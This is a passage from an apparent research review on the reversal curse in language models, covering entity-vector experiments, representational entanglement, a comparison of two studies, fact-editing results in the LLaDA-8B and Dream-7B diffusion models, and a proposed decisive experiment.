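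They tested this by replacing names with a learned vector for each entity. The model predicted an object by comparing its output with every entity's vector. The training text contained both directions for one set of entities and only one direction for another. An ordinary transformer then ranked the missing inverses highly. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead gave every entity a two-token name and trained on the names as usual, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of the model's depth.

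This explains how a model could use one record in both directions. If the same vector represents Paul as an answer and as a subject, training on the fact that he is Ruth's husband can change the vector the model later starts from when asked for his wife. If the vectors are separate, they can differ completely, as they did for bridge entities in the ordinary two-hop model.

Wang and Sun identify a second obstacle, which they call entanglement. People with similar names activate some of the same internal units, so an update meant for one also affects the other. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the activations for two people, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the changes that training calls for in their representations. For a simplified layer, the first person's representation actually changes by an amount proportional to

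$$|\alpha|^2 g_a + (\alpha \cdot \beta)\, g_b.$$

With $\alpha = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0, 1, 1)$, this equals $2g_a + g_b$, so a third of the total weight goes to a change meant for someone else.

Both obstacles matter in their experiments. They built a model that first turns each name into a vector, then predicts the object's vector instead of the words of its name. With one layer for each stage it scored 0.86, but with three layers for names and 18 for prediction it scored 0.23. Sharing each first or last name among more people also lowered the score. A memory layer that keeps names apart recovered much of the lost score, but adding it to a standard transformer that still predicted names did not help. So keeping people apart isn't enough if the model represents each person differently in the two roles.

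The fix depends on information that a model normally has to learn. The designers specified where each name ends, and the memory layer assumes that every name belongs to exactly one entity, so it would handle synonyms badly. The hypothesis also can't explain every result. Kim and colleagues used ordinary next-token training on names with many shared parts, and some of their models succeeded. Wang and Sun used a weight decay of 0.25, at which the kinship models would probably have failed too. Coda-Forno and colleagues used three-token facts, which have no multi-part names to entangle, and next-token training still failed.

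### An experiment that could decide

The two main studies may both be right about their own models, because they differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Kim and colleagues | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Families in which many facts imply one another | 20 relations, each with an inverse |
| Successful training | Next-token with strong weight decay | Two masking methods |
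| State examined | End of each person's name | Position of the answer, in the feed-forward block |
| Test | Product of two states through a fitted matrix | Distance, and a linear classifier on differences |

Nobody has applied both kinds of test to the same model.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) partly answer this for large pretrained models in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They fitted bilinear probes to relations between word meanings, such as "robin" and "bird", and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. They also swapped the two words and checked whether the prediction changed to the inverse relation. This is a fairer test than transposing a matrix, because the probe has separate matrices for the two relations and never trains on the same pair in both orders. The models encoded the effect of swapping the words only moderately well for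 one-way relations, and less well for symmetric ones. But these relations are between word meanings, and models might store individual facts differently.

Editing facts gives more direct evidence about how they are stored. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the masked diffusion models that had partly avoided the reversal curse in earlier tests. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer to reversed questions.

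| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A forward edit had almost no effect on reversed questions. The researchers trace this to the first layer, where the model mixes the wording of the relation into the state of whichever entity the question names. The next few layers use this mixture to look up the fact, so the model retrieves it differently when a question starts from Ruth than when it starts from Paul. On a scale where 1 means a question fully activates an edit, reversed questions averaged 0.08 after a forward edit and 0.56 after an edit in both directions.

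This is evidence that these two models store a fact and its inverse separately, but it isn't conclusive. The editing method was designed to change what one route retrieves, so it could miss a record that both routes share. Forward edits also raised scores on judging reversed statements, from 31% to 39% in LLaDA and from 18% to 32% in Dream. Constrained fine-tuning, a less targeted kind of edit, didn't improve the answers to reversed questions either.

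A more decisive test could use the successful kinship models and the families whose parents the text never states. Researchers could edit a stated fact so that Julian becomes Emily's son instead of Ebony's, training the model only to produce "Julian" and never "Emily". They would then ask for Julian's mother. If the answer changed to Emily, the model would have to be deriving the mother from the stated fact or storing both in the same place. If it stayed the same, the edit might have left a second copy unchanged, so researchers would also need to train the model to change the son while keeping its answer about the mother fixed. If this were as easy as changing one of two unrelated facts, the model would have two records.

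Running the same edits on masked models trained on the same families would show whether the difference comes from the training method or from the data.
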